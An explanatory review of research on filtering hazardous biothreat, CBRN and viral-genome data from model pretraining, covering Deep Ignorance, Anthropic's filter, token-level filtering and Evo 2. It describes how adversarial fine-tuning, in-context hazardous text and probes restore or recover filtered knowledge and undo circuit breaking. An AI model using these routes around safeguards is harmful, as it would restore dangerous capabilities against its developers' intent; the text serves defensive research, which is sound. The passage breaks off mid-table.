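O'Brien and colleagues ran this experiment in 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They trained language models from scratch with and without biothreat text and compared their scores on tests of biothreat knowledge. On the harder of the two main tests, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing, while their general scores barely changed. They still scored lower than the unfiltered model after substantial adversarial fine-tuning. But they could use hazardous text supplied in the prompt, and O'Brien now worries that the paper made filtering look better than it is.

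### A blocklist, then a classifier

To build the blocklist, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, read WMDP's biothreat proxy papers and list their specialised terms. The paper's main text gives the number of proxy papers as 24,453, but an appendix gives 15,231, the number in the filter's training set. Llama then judged whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if the labelled papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, so a term could stay on the list even if it appeared more often in ordinary biology papers. A document needed at least two listed terms to be flagged.

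The second stage was a classifier based on ModernBERT-Large, a small model that scores text instead of writing it. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. The experts who built the WMDP collection had labelled only scientific papers, and O'Brien and colleagues worried that the classifier would miss the same knowledge in other kinds of writing, so they had a language model rewrite each hazardous paper as an article, a lecture transcript and an exam. They also had Llama label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged. Training on rewrites is a sensible way to prepare a classifier for rewording, but one model's rewrites probably vary less than what people write, and the training text was all in English.

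The classifier read long documents in pieces. If any piece scored above the threshold, the filter removed the whole document.

Building the filter and running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. About half of that went into generating the rewritten papers, and less than a third into running the classifier. The share should be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, because training would take more computation and filtering would take the same amount.

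### How the experiment isolated the filter's effect

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a phase called annealing, also included scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and question-and-answer examples. The researchers used more science in this phase than usual so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for filtering to make a difference.

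They mainly compared three versions:

- **Unfiltered:** the model trained on everything.
- **Strong filter:** the blocklist alone decided. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second.
- **Weak filter:** the first phase was the same, but in the second phase the classifier could rescue documents that the blocklist had flagged. The filter removed 4.96% of the documents in that phase, and rescued documents took their place to keep the share of science about the same.

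"Weak" is a relative term here, since this version also lost every flagged document in the much larger first phase.

The filtered models trained on a little of their text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The architecture and training settings were also identical, so the researchers could attribute differences in knowledge to the filter. Nobody outside YouTube can switch off Content ID to run a comparable experiment.

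### What the filtered models knew

Deep Ignorance used two versions of the WMDP biology test. The first was multiple choice, without the 405 questions that other models had answered correctly from the options alone. The second hid the options, and the researchers counted the model's choice as whichever of the four answers it assigned the highest probability. This version is harder because the model can't compare the options and rule some out. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

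O'Brien and colleagues also gave the models four general tests, including MMLU. The table shows the results for these models and a fourth, for which the classifier could save documents from removal in both phases.

| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
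| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

All the filtered models scored close to 25% when the options were hidden, but on multiple-choice questions, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The filtered models may have kept some of the knowledge, or they may have used tricks that still worked after the easiest questions were removed.

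Another possible explanation was that the filter had removed so many exam-style documents that the models no longer understood the format. To check, the researchers gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two percentage points on the biology questions, so the gap remained.

The strictness of the filter made surprisingly little difference. All the filtered models in the table have average scores on the two biology tests within one point of each other. The weak filter did slightly better than the strong one on multiple choice and slightly worse with the options hidden.

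The general benchmark scores support the claim that filtering did little damage, but small differences between them aren't reliable. The unfiltered model scores 44.9% on MMLU in one of the paper's tables and 45.7% in another. It scores 47.1% and 51.9% in the same two tables on LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage. LAMBADA also accounts for nearly all of the apparent improvement in the average score with the weak filter, so we shouldn't conclude that filtering made the model better.

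Deep Ignorance compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method applied to a finished model. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the answer options were hidden. So before any tampering, filtering had no clear advantage over a method that doesn't require training a new model.

### What the filter removed by mistake

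The paper reports precision and recall for the blocklist but not for the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure either stage's accuracy on the actual training data, because labelling enough documents would have been very difficult. They acknowledge that the filters probably had high false positive rates.

Llama's labels allow a rough estimate of how many harmless documents the blocklist removed. Of the roughly 75,000 flagged web pages it labelled, Llama judged 8,538, or about 11%, to contain biothreat proxy knowledge. That share may be too high, since the researchers had told it to count borderline cases. Across the whole first phase, the blocklist removed about 34.5 million documents. If the same share held for all of them, around 30 million were harmless, or nearly eight for each one that contained proxy knowledge.

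The classifier's results suggest a similar figure. With its threshold raised to 0.5, it would have removed 0.94% of the documents in the first phase, about a ninth of what the blocklist removed. The classifier had learned partly from Llama's labels, so this isn't independent confirmation.

The classifier reduced these errors in the second phase, but it left some strange ones. The researchers published random samples of documents that the weak filter had removed, which included:

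- a Wikipedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament that ended early because of the pandemic
- a news report on oil prices and the Omicron variant
- a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering
- an English-to-French translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring
- a review of whether infections play a part in Crohn's disease

Pages about the social and economic effects of COVID-19 were a common source of errors. Most of the documents removed from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange were probably harmless. The researchers suggest that translation exercises may have confused a classifier trained only on English. The very low threshold must also have contributed.

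A better classifier should keep the text about a basketball tournament, which is unrelated to virology. The Crohn's disease paper is harder to classify because it covers bacteria, viruses and human disease, which makes it much closer to the hazardous material. A filter that tries to catch nearly everything hazardous will probably remove some papers like it.

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much because they were more worried about leaving hazardous documents in. In their plain-language account, they say they were surprised that losing around 10% of the training data did so little harm, and that after seeing the results they came to see removing too little as the more common danger.

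That conclusion is reasonable for the abilities the researchers tested, but the tests provide less evidence about medicine and biology. They plotted scores for school and college biology separately but did not list the numbers. They left virology and medical genetics out of this biology group because both subjects overlap with WMDP, and left them out of the non-biology group too. Virology still counts towards the overall MMLU score, but as only one of 57 subjects. A model could therefore know very little about hepatitis B and still do well on most of these tests.

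It is also hard to say how much of a loss in virology should count as damage, since the filter was meant to cause some of it. A developer would have to decide which parts of virology a nurse or a vaccine researcher needs. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that question by using the existing WMDP benchmark as their target.

Unlike Content ID's mistakes, the filter's fall on the model's users, who are unlikely to know that a missing document explains a poor answer.

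### Training the knowledge back in

To test resistance to tampering, the researchers fine-tuned their models on the hazardous WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. This was a demanding test because the WMDP questions draw on the same collection of papers.

The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. With circuit breaking alone, the model's knowledge returned to the unfiltered level after only a little fine-tuning.

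Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also weakened circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so they could remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without meaning to.

O'Brien and colleagues call this tamper resistance, as opposed to robustness. They counted filtering as successful if the filtered model still scored below the unfiltered one after the attack, and they did not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. The University of Oxford's (2025) announcement of the study quoted Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The rising scores show that this claim was too strong.

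It is hard to know how much real protection a model gains from resisting 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The researchers compared their attack with ten earlier studies of fine-tuning on dual-use biology, none of which went beyond 3,000 steps. But they concede that the 300 million tokens in their attack is still not a large amount. Anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can probably continue for thousands more at little extra cost.

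The researchers expect some protection because attackers would struggle to find good data. The WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover material that experts considered safe to release. Someone who wanted to teach a model real weapons knowledge would need to find more dangerous documents and know enough to choose among them. However, the researchers admit that nobody understands how the effort put into such a collection relates to how well it works.

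Another experiment partly supports the argument. The researchers fine-tuned models on the removed documents that the classifier considered most hazardous. This raised biology scores less than fine-tuning on the same amount of text from the WMDP papers, especially when the answer options were hidden, so expert selection seems to matter. But the researchers expect the difference to shrink if an attacker has everything the filter removed, and they withheld those documents as a precaution.

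The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts, then mixed the results into the second training phase. This slowed later fine-tuning slightly on multiple choice, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. One likely reason is that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

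### Hazardous text in the prompt

A model can use a fact it didn't learn in training if the user supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of the WMDP papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the summaries, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant summary.

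This is a serious limitation because many AI systems now search the web. A model that never saw a paper in training may find it while answering a question, and filtering the training data cannot prevent the model from using it.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from answering reliably even when the prompt included the summary, but fine-tuning could undo that protection. No defence the researchers tested, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text.

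In a footnote to the 2025 version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues argued that a model with a search tool would probably give an attacker little extra help, since the attacker could use the search tool directly. O'Brien (2026), the first author, took this back in a forum post. He explained that he knows how to program and still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. An attacker who already has the right papers might likewise benefit from a model that can read and apply them.

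O'Brien also wrote that he was "somewhat worried" that the paper had been too rosy about filtering. He thought it should have put more emphasis on the finding that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models. He had changed his view of how much a capable model can do with information it has just been given. The experimental results are the same, and the original paper did report these failures.

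For a closed model, the same weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep dual-use papers in a separate database and let the model consult them only when working for a trusted user. This could also repair some of the filter's mistakes, since a vaccine researcher with access to the database could recover much of the virology that the filter had removed. The developer would have to decide which users to trust.

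### Other hazards and larger models

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research team, one of which had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. Their explanation is that scientific facts are precise and come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from almost anywhere. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, and the models were small.

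The difference in size is also the main difficulty in applying the biology results to frontier models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). That is more than 400 times as many as the models in the experiment, which handled only text and were not trained as chatbots.

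The unfiltered model wasn't especially knowledgeable even for its size. With the answer options hidden, it scored only 11 percentage points above chance, so the filter had little knowledge to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger but was trained on far more text. It scored 64.6% on multiple choice, while their own unfiltered model scored 43.2% in the same comparison. A filter might still keep a model like Llama close to chance, but we can't tell from this experiment.

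Larger models generally learn more from each document, so the ones a filter misses may matter more. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found, in models of up to 521 million parameters, that even a small increase in the error rate of a fairly accurate classifier made filtering much less effective. It also found that very aggressive filtering worked well given enough scale, because larger models could learn the wanted knowledge from the remaining text. That favours removing too much, as O'Brien and colleagues did, over removing too little. But the models were much smaller than theirs, so applying the trend to frontier models takes an even longer extrapolation.

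Removing harmless text could also hurt a model's performance more when good data is scarce. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied that situation and found that a language model can do best with no filter at all. The paper appears to concern filters meant to improve data quality, so it doesn't show how much a hazard filter would reduce performance. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a large developer could discard 30 million harmless documents with as little effect on performance as this experiment did.

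A more capable model might also work out the information the filter removed. Someone replying to O'Brien's announcement argued that preventing this would mean removing basic chemistry and biology or weakening the model's reasoning. The experiment mostly tested whether small models could recall facts, so it provides little evidence either way.

O'Brien notes that Anthropic reached the same broad conclusion as Deep Ignorance with a different method, but that OpenAI had reported negative results, which he found hard to reconcile with the positive ones. Glarou and Jaggi found in 2026 that filtering resists tampering better than unlearning, which agrees with the main comparison in Deep Ignorance. These studies don't establish how well the protection would hold in a frontier model.

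Developers are already presenting data removal as a safeguard. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). However, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of a model released in July, so the company may have cut the data only from the later training. The original model could then already have learned much of what Moonshot wanted to remove.

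O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to help for a while but to become inadequate as models improve. He argues that open-weight developers need a way to stop models from learning hazardous material and from reasoning about it when it appears in the prompt. He argues that this will take new science because scaling up known techniques won't be enough.

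## How good the classifier must be: Anthropic's CBRN filter and token-level filtering

A developer filtering for a less studied hazard would lack the expert labels that O'Brien and colleagues had. Two experiments suggest the consequences. In Anthropic's experiment, adding the classifier with the best test score eliminated the filter's benefit. In the other, researchers compared removing words with removing whole documents and deliberately introduced errors into the filter's decisions. Both bear on how much hazardous text a filter can miss before the model learns the subject anyway.

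### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pretraining data and trained models from scratch on the rest.

Anthropic's researchers first compared several ways of scoring a document. The method that needed the least compute measured how densely names from a list of CBRN-related terms occurred. Another learned from labelled examples which words and word pairs were suspicious. A third compared two language models, one of which had trained on harmful CBRN text. If that model predicted a document much better than the ordinary model did, the document probably resembled the harmful text.

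The two most accurate methods used a language model to classify documents. In one, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model, a description of harmful content and used it to classify whether each document matched. In the other, they fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples.

The researchers had no labeled documents to test these classifiers on, so they had Sonnet write some. Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of Sonnet trained only to be helpful produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The researchers scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94.

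Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers scanned it with the small model. They then tried adding Sonnet as a second step, presumably to review what the small model had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on WMDP than a model trained on everything, even though the classifiers' test scores had suggested that this two-step filter would be the best.

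If Sonnet was only reviewing flagged documents, it could have cancelled the filter's benefit by restoring hazardous ones, but that wouldn't explain a score above the unfiltered model's. The small rise may be noise or may come from the documents that replaced the removed ones, since the researchers kept the two training sets the same size.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones. The test was easy because every document answered an exam question, and the harmful and harmless questions came from different exams. A real corpus contains journal articles, forum arguments and news reports, many of them much closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless. The researchers also suspect that harm is hard to define in a written instruction and easier to learn from examples. The Deep Ignorance results fit that explanation, because a second filtering step trained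 on labelled papers kept many documents that would otherwise have been removed, without giving the model noticeably more biothreat knowledge.

Anthropic therefore used the small model alone. Adding the list of names brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents containing them. The researchers also read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. This checked the filter's precision but couldn't show what it had missed.

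With the threshold at 0.939, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% relative reduction, because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

share of the advantage kept = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 67%

The filter removed the other third, which means the model got about three fewer questions right in every hundred. By the same formula, the weak filter in Deep Ignorance removed 50% of the advantage on multiple-choice questions and 84% when the options were hidden, although the models and questions were different.

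The 33% could understate the effect on knowledge, because models can guess some WMDP answers from the options alone. If a model that knew nothing scored 28%, for example, the filter would have removed about half of what the unfiltered model knew. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so the experiment shows little about a model that knows the subject well. Anthropic also did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

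### Removing words instead of documents

Anthropic's filter kept or discarded whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, published in January 2026 by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, tests removing individual tokens instead.

Radford had an early reason to think that short passages could teach a model a lot. GPT-2, a language model he and his colleagues trained in 2019, learned basic French from English web pages, some of which quoted a few French phrases. A document filter can't remove many such passages without also discarding a lot of harmless text. When Rathi and Radford filtered for medicine, their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Many of the documents it didn't flag also contained medical tokens.

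If a biography spends one sentence on its subject's heart operation, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole biography, while a token filter can remove just that sentence. The researchers tried two kinds of token filtering. With loss masking, the medical words stay in the model's input as context for what follows, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the words with a placeholder, so they never reach the model.

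Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to test dangerous abilities directly. They used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. They mostly measured knowledge by loss, which is how badly a model predicts a text. A high loss on medical papers and a low loss on biology papers would mean the filter was working.

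For the same rise in medical loss, token filtering harmed biology performance less than document filtering did, and this advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, training an unfiltered model to the same medical loss took about one-thirtieth of the compute used for the document-filtered model, and about one seven-thousandth of the compute used for the model trained with token removal.

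Those ratios can be converted to model sizes because training compute in these experiments rose with roughly the square of the number of parameters. The document-filtered model was therefore about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model was about as good as one with 20 million.

The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and when asked how adults get botulism, one listed bullying and social media as causes. The models scored slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, with no noticeable change in other subjects.

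Models trained with token removal were also easier to train to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model with token removal refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### How the labels are made, and what happens when they are wrong

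Nobody has a large collection of text in which experts have marked every medical word, so Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They picked 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count, not just "catheter".

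This was too expensive for the full corpus, so they labelled a sample and trained a small classifier on 8.2 million tokens from it, which scored an F1 of 0.894 on web text. Their document classifier scored higher, at 0.941, but was the worse filter. The two scores measure different tasks, but the result is another reason not to choose a filter by its F1.

To see how much errors mattered, the researchers flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random. The classifier already disagreed with 11% of the automatic labels. The first extra errors did the most damage, and later ones added progressively less.

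Lowering the threshold, which trades precision for recall, can compensate for a poor classifier. Rathi and Radford varied the amount removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. They wanted a model that was poor at medicine but good at biology, and stricter filters came closer to this as long as the model was large enough to learn the other subjects from the remaining tokens. The strictest filters still made the models somewhat worse at everything.

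F1 is a poor guide to this choice because it gives precision and recall equal weight. The blocklist in Deep Ignorance had 98% recall and 44% precision, which gives an F1 of 0.61. A classifier with 85% recall and 85% precision would have an F1 of 0.85 but would leave more than seven times as much of the target text in the corpus.

The random flips may also make lowering the threshold look like a more reliable remedy than it is. They scatter errors across all kinds of medical text, while a real classifier may miss mainly text in one language, such as Chinese. A lower threshold might then remove a lot of harmless English text before it caught the Chinese text the classifier had missed.

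Token classifiers can learn from coarse or noisy labels, which helps developers who have few good ones. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens than those trained on token labels. In another test, a weak classifier labelled the training text for a stronger one. The stronger token classifier outperformed the weak one, but the stronger document classifier did consistently worse than the weak one. One possible reason is that a document provides hundreds of token labels, whose errors can partly cancel out, but only one document label.

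### Labelled examples as the reference database

With Content ID, one faulty reference file can cause thousands of false claims, but only against uploads that sound like that recording. In a hazard filter, the labelled examples serve the same purpose as the reference files, and their errors can spread further. If someone labels papers on vaccine manufacturing as hazardous, the classifier may learn to remove text on the whole subject, including documents that don't closely resemble any of those papers. If the labels leave out a hazardous subject, the classifier may miss it everywhere.

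Some apparent errors result from decisions about what a category includes. Rathi and Radford counted neurology and virology as medicine but left out psychiatry and epidemiology, and the filter applied those choices to the whole corpus.

Bad labels are also harder to correct than faulty reference files. YouTube can delete a faulty file and release every claim that came from it, but a developer who discovers a batch of bad labels has to retrain the classifier, filter the corpus again and train a new language model.

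The developer may not discover them if the same labels decide what counts as success. Glarou and Jaggi, who also used medicine as a stand-in, used the same classifier to choose which documents to remove and to sort the held-out documents for evaluation. They point out that the filter and the evaluation may therefore share blind spots, and used outside medical texts and exams as a further check. Anthropic's experiment has a similar weakness. WMDP supplied both the questions behind the harmful test documents and the exam for the finished model, so neither test would show whether the filter had missed a kind of weapons knowledge that WMDP doesn't cover.

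### How much missed text teaches the model anyway

The most direct measurement comes from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and let a chosen share of the Spanish text past the filter. They made the Spanish stories by translating the English ones, so they knew exactly what the filter missed. The model's Spanish improved quickly even when only a small share got through. But 1% of the Spanish text was about 7 million tokens, and Spanish was far more common in this corpus than weapons text is on the web.

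Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured more of the curve, though for an image generator. They trained the same model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones, and then gave it 10,000 prompts, most designed to produce unsafe results.

| Unsafe share of the training images | Unsafe share of the generated images |
|---:|---:|
| 9.6% | 26.4% |
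| 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 0% | 16.6% |

Cutting the share of unsafe training images from 9.6% to 1.2% lowered the share of unsafe outputs by about six percentage points, and removing the last 1.2% lowered it by another four. Per percentage point removed, the second step reduced unsafe outputs nearly five times as much as the first. Even with no unsafe images in training, one output in six was unsafe, probably because the model could combine harmless elements into something harmful.

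The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When the training set had 1 million images, 96,000 unsafe ones led to 26.2% unsafe outputs. When it had nearly 8 million, the same 96,000 led to 20.6%. A developer who knows only how many hazardous documents a filter missed therefore can't tell how much they will affect the model.

Individual facts seem to behave differently. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed more than a million invented biographies with ordinary web text. When the biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the details. At 40%, it got about 80% of them right. Below the threshold, more training didn't help much. In a similar test with fewer biographies, a smaller model was trained on text about each person about 3,000 times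 and still learned almost nothing.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it for whatever most improves its predictions overall, so it doesn't store facts that appear too rarely. Learning therefore depends on how often each fact appears, and a model may learn more of a procedure from 100 missed documents that all describe it than from 1,000 that each mention something different.

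These results are compatible because Spanish is a general skill and a birthday is an isolated fact. Almost any Spanish story teaches some Spanish, so the first few that the filter misses can teach a model a lot. A page about one person's birthday teaches nothing about anyone else's. Weapons knowledge probably includes both kinds. A small amount of missed text might make a model fluent in the vocabulary and methods of virology, while a particular laboratory detail might need many repetitions. Scientific facts are also more connected than birthdays, so a model could infer some from others, and the threshold for learning them may be less sharp.

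The threshold also falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues found that the frequency needed for a model to learn a fact was roughly proportional to the model's size to the power of −1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in existing model families, including Llama 2, using the popularity of Wikipedia pages as a rough measure of how often facts appear online.

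Suppose 2,000 documents contain a hazardous fact, and a small model needs at least 50 of them to learn it. A filter with 95% recall leaves 100 documents, so the model learns the fact. A filter with 99% recall leaves 20, so it doesn't. If a model ten times larger, trained on the same text, could learn the fact from four documents, the filter would need a recall above 99.8%. These invented numbers show how a filter that works in a small experiment could fail for a larger model even if it misses the same number of documents.

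Copyright enforcement has no such threshold, because each missed copy is a separate loss. Raising recall from 95% to 99% removes about four-fifths of the remaining damage (somewhat less if viewers move to the surviving copies). The same improvement in a hazard filter could prevent a model from learning one fact but have no effect on whether it learns another.

This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, report the same trend for models trained on proteins. Both studies compare filtered models with unfiltered ones of the same size, and the gap widens because the filtered models improve more slowly as they grow. If the 7,000-fold slowdown and the relation between compute and size still held at a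 trillion parameters, a filtered model of that size would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 12 billion. The slowdown might well be greater at that size, since it grew throughout the experiments. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse if very large models learn to use the few samples the filter misses.

What the filtered model can do matters more to a developer than how far it falls behind an unfiltered one. Neither set of experiments establishes how much hazardous text the filter can safely miss for a frontier model.

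Two further results suggest that the safe amount may be small. Rathi and Radford found that leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made filtering about ten times less effective, which is a reason not to filter only the later stages. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned a document-filtered model with about 1 billion parameters on medical papers. After roughly 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, it predicted the text of such papers as well as the unfiltered model, which had seen around 4 billion tokens of the kind the filter removed. Some of this recovery probably came from learning the style of medical papers. The same 100,000 tokens would probably also have less effect if they were scattered through pretraining, because fine-tuning delivers them all at once, after everything else.

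Shilov and colleagues propose a method that is less affected by hazardous text the classifier misses. They reserve a small part of the model for the unwanted subject and let labelled hazardous text change only that part. Missed text mostly changes the same part too, because the model already uses it for that subject. After training, they delete that part. In the Spanish experiment, the final model learned only as much from 144 million missed tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from about 1 million. The method needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general knowledge, and the researchers have tested it only on models with up to 254 million parameters.

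### Where the wrong removals fall

If misses are so harmful, a developer has good reason to accept low precision. Wrong removals do little harm overall, as in the base-rate example, but they mostly affect the sciences closest to the target.

Shilov and colleagues measured this on Wikipedia with biology as the unwanted subject. One filter removed only the articles classified as biology. A stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science, because those articles might contain some biology. The table shows how much less or more compute an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model on each kind of text.

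| Filter | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology only | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
| Biology and neighbouring sciences | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |

The stricter filter removed hardly any more biology than the looser one, but it greatly reduced the models' knowledge of neighbouring sciences. General knowledge improved under both filters because the freed training time went to history, geography and culture. A developer who looked only at general knowledge would have preferred the stricter filter.

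The strict filter was an extreme case, since it removed the neighbouring subjects on purpose. Glarou and Jaggi found a milder version of the same pattern with an ordinary medical classifier. Their document filter left general performance almost unchanged at every model size but made the models noticeably worse at biology questions. Loss on those questions rose about a quarter to a third as much as it did on medical questions. Some of this decline may be unavoidable, because models also learn biology from medical papers, which even a perfect medical filter would remove.

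Token filtering reduces the problem by keeping the harmless parts of flagged documents, but doesn't eliminate it. In models of about 1 billion parameters, Glarou and Jaggi's token filter suppressed medicine more than twice as strongly as their document filter, but also did more than twice as much damage to biology. Even with the better trade-off that Rathi and Radford found, the developer has to decide how much biology to give up.

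Anthropic saw the same trade-off in its CBRN experiment, where chemistry and biology scores fell most when the filter was too aggressive. At the threshold Anthropic chose, neither score dropped significantly, but the model kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing on the weapons questions.

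## Filtering viral genomes and cyber security text

A text filter has to judge what each document is about, which has proved hard in experiments so far. Genome data is easier to filter because databases label each sequence with the organism it came from. Evo 2's developers could therefore exclude a whole group of viruses by name when training the model, which works on DNA. This made Evo 2 poor at predicting those viruses, although other researchers recovered part of the ability with a little further training. Cyber security text has no such labels, and the same explanation of a software flaw helps both defenders and attackers. Developers have published very little about trying to filter cyber security text.

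### What Evo 2 does and what its developers left out

Evo 2 learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text. It predicts the next nucleotide (one of the four chemical letters of DNA) from the ones before it, and picks up patterns that evolution has left in genomes. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that the model was trained on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides from over 128,000 genomes. Arc, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built the model with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities, and released its weights, code and training data.

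A model that has learned what working DNA looks like can spot mutations that are likely to disrupt its function. In tests on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 distinguished harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones with over 90% accuracy. It can also write new sequences. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that researchers tested 285 of the model's designs for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 worked. Doctors might one day use such viruses to treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

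The same abilities could help someone design a more dangerous human virus. The developers therefore excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept bacteriophages.

This filter needs no threshold, and nobody has to decide whether a particular sequence is hazardous. Rewording isn't a problem either, since a journalist's article can't paraphrase a virus's genome. But the label records what a virus infects, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. The filter removes a harmless plant virus along with Ebola and does nothing about dangerous bacteria. It also makes the model less useful to a vaccine researcher who wants to know how a human virus might change.

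According to Arc Institute, the exclusion weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses, and the sequences it generated for the proteins of dangerous viruses were "effectively random".

### BioRiskEval: can the missing ability come back?

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well the exclusion would hold up against someone trying to undo it. They built a framework called BioRiskEval, which measures three abilities:

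- **Sequence modelling:** how well the model predicts the genomes of viruses that infect humans. The measure is perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. Guessing evenly among the four nucleotides would give a perplexity of 4.
- **Mutation effects:** whether the model ranks mutations in the same order as laboratory experiments do. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The test covers about 156,000 mutations from 16 experiments.
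- **Virulence:** how well the model's internal activity predicts the deadliness of influenza strains in mice, based on 369 records.

They tried adversarial fine-tuning and a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activity. A probe can detect information that doesn't show in the model's normal output.

Fine-tuning quickly restored the model's ability to predict sequences from close relatives of the viruses used. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one processor, the model could predict a species it had never seen about as well as harmless DNA from its original training data. Fine-tuning helped less with more distant relatives. When the researchers left a whole genus (a group of related species) out of the fine-tuning data, perplexity on that genus fell by about 20% in one case and hardly changed in another.

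The table gives the correlations for the other two abilities. The last column shows a probe's results on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences. These results were calculated from the percentages that Wei and colleagues report.

| Ability | Evo 2's normal output | Normal output after fine-tuning | Probe on Evo 2, no fine-tuning | Probe on Llama |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
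| Mutation effects | 0.034 | 0.164 | 0.159 | about 0.10 |
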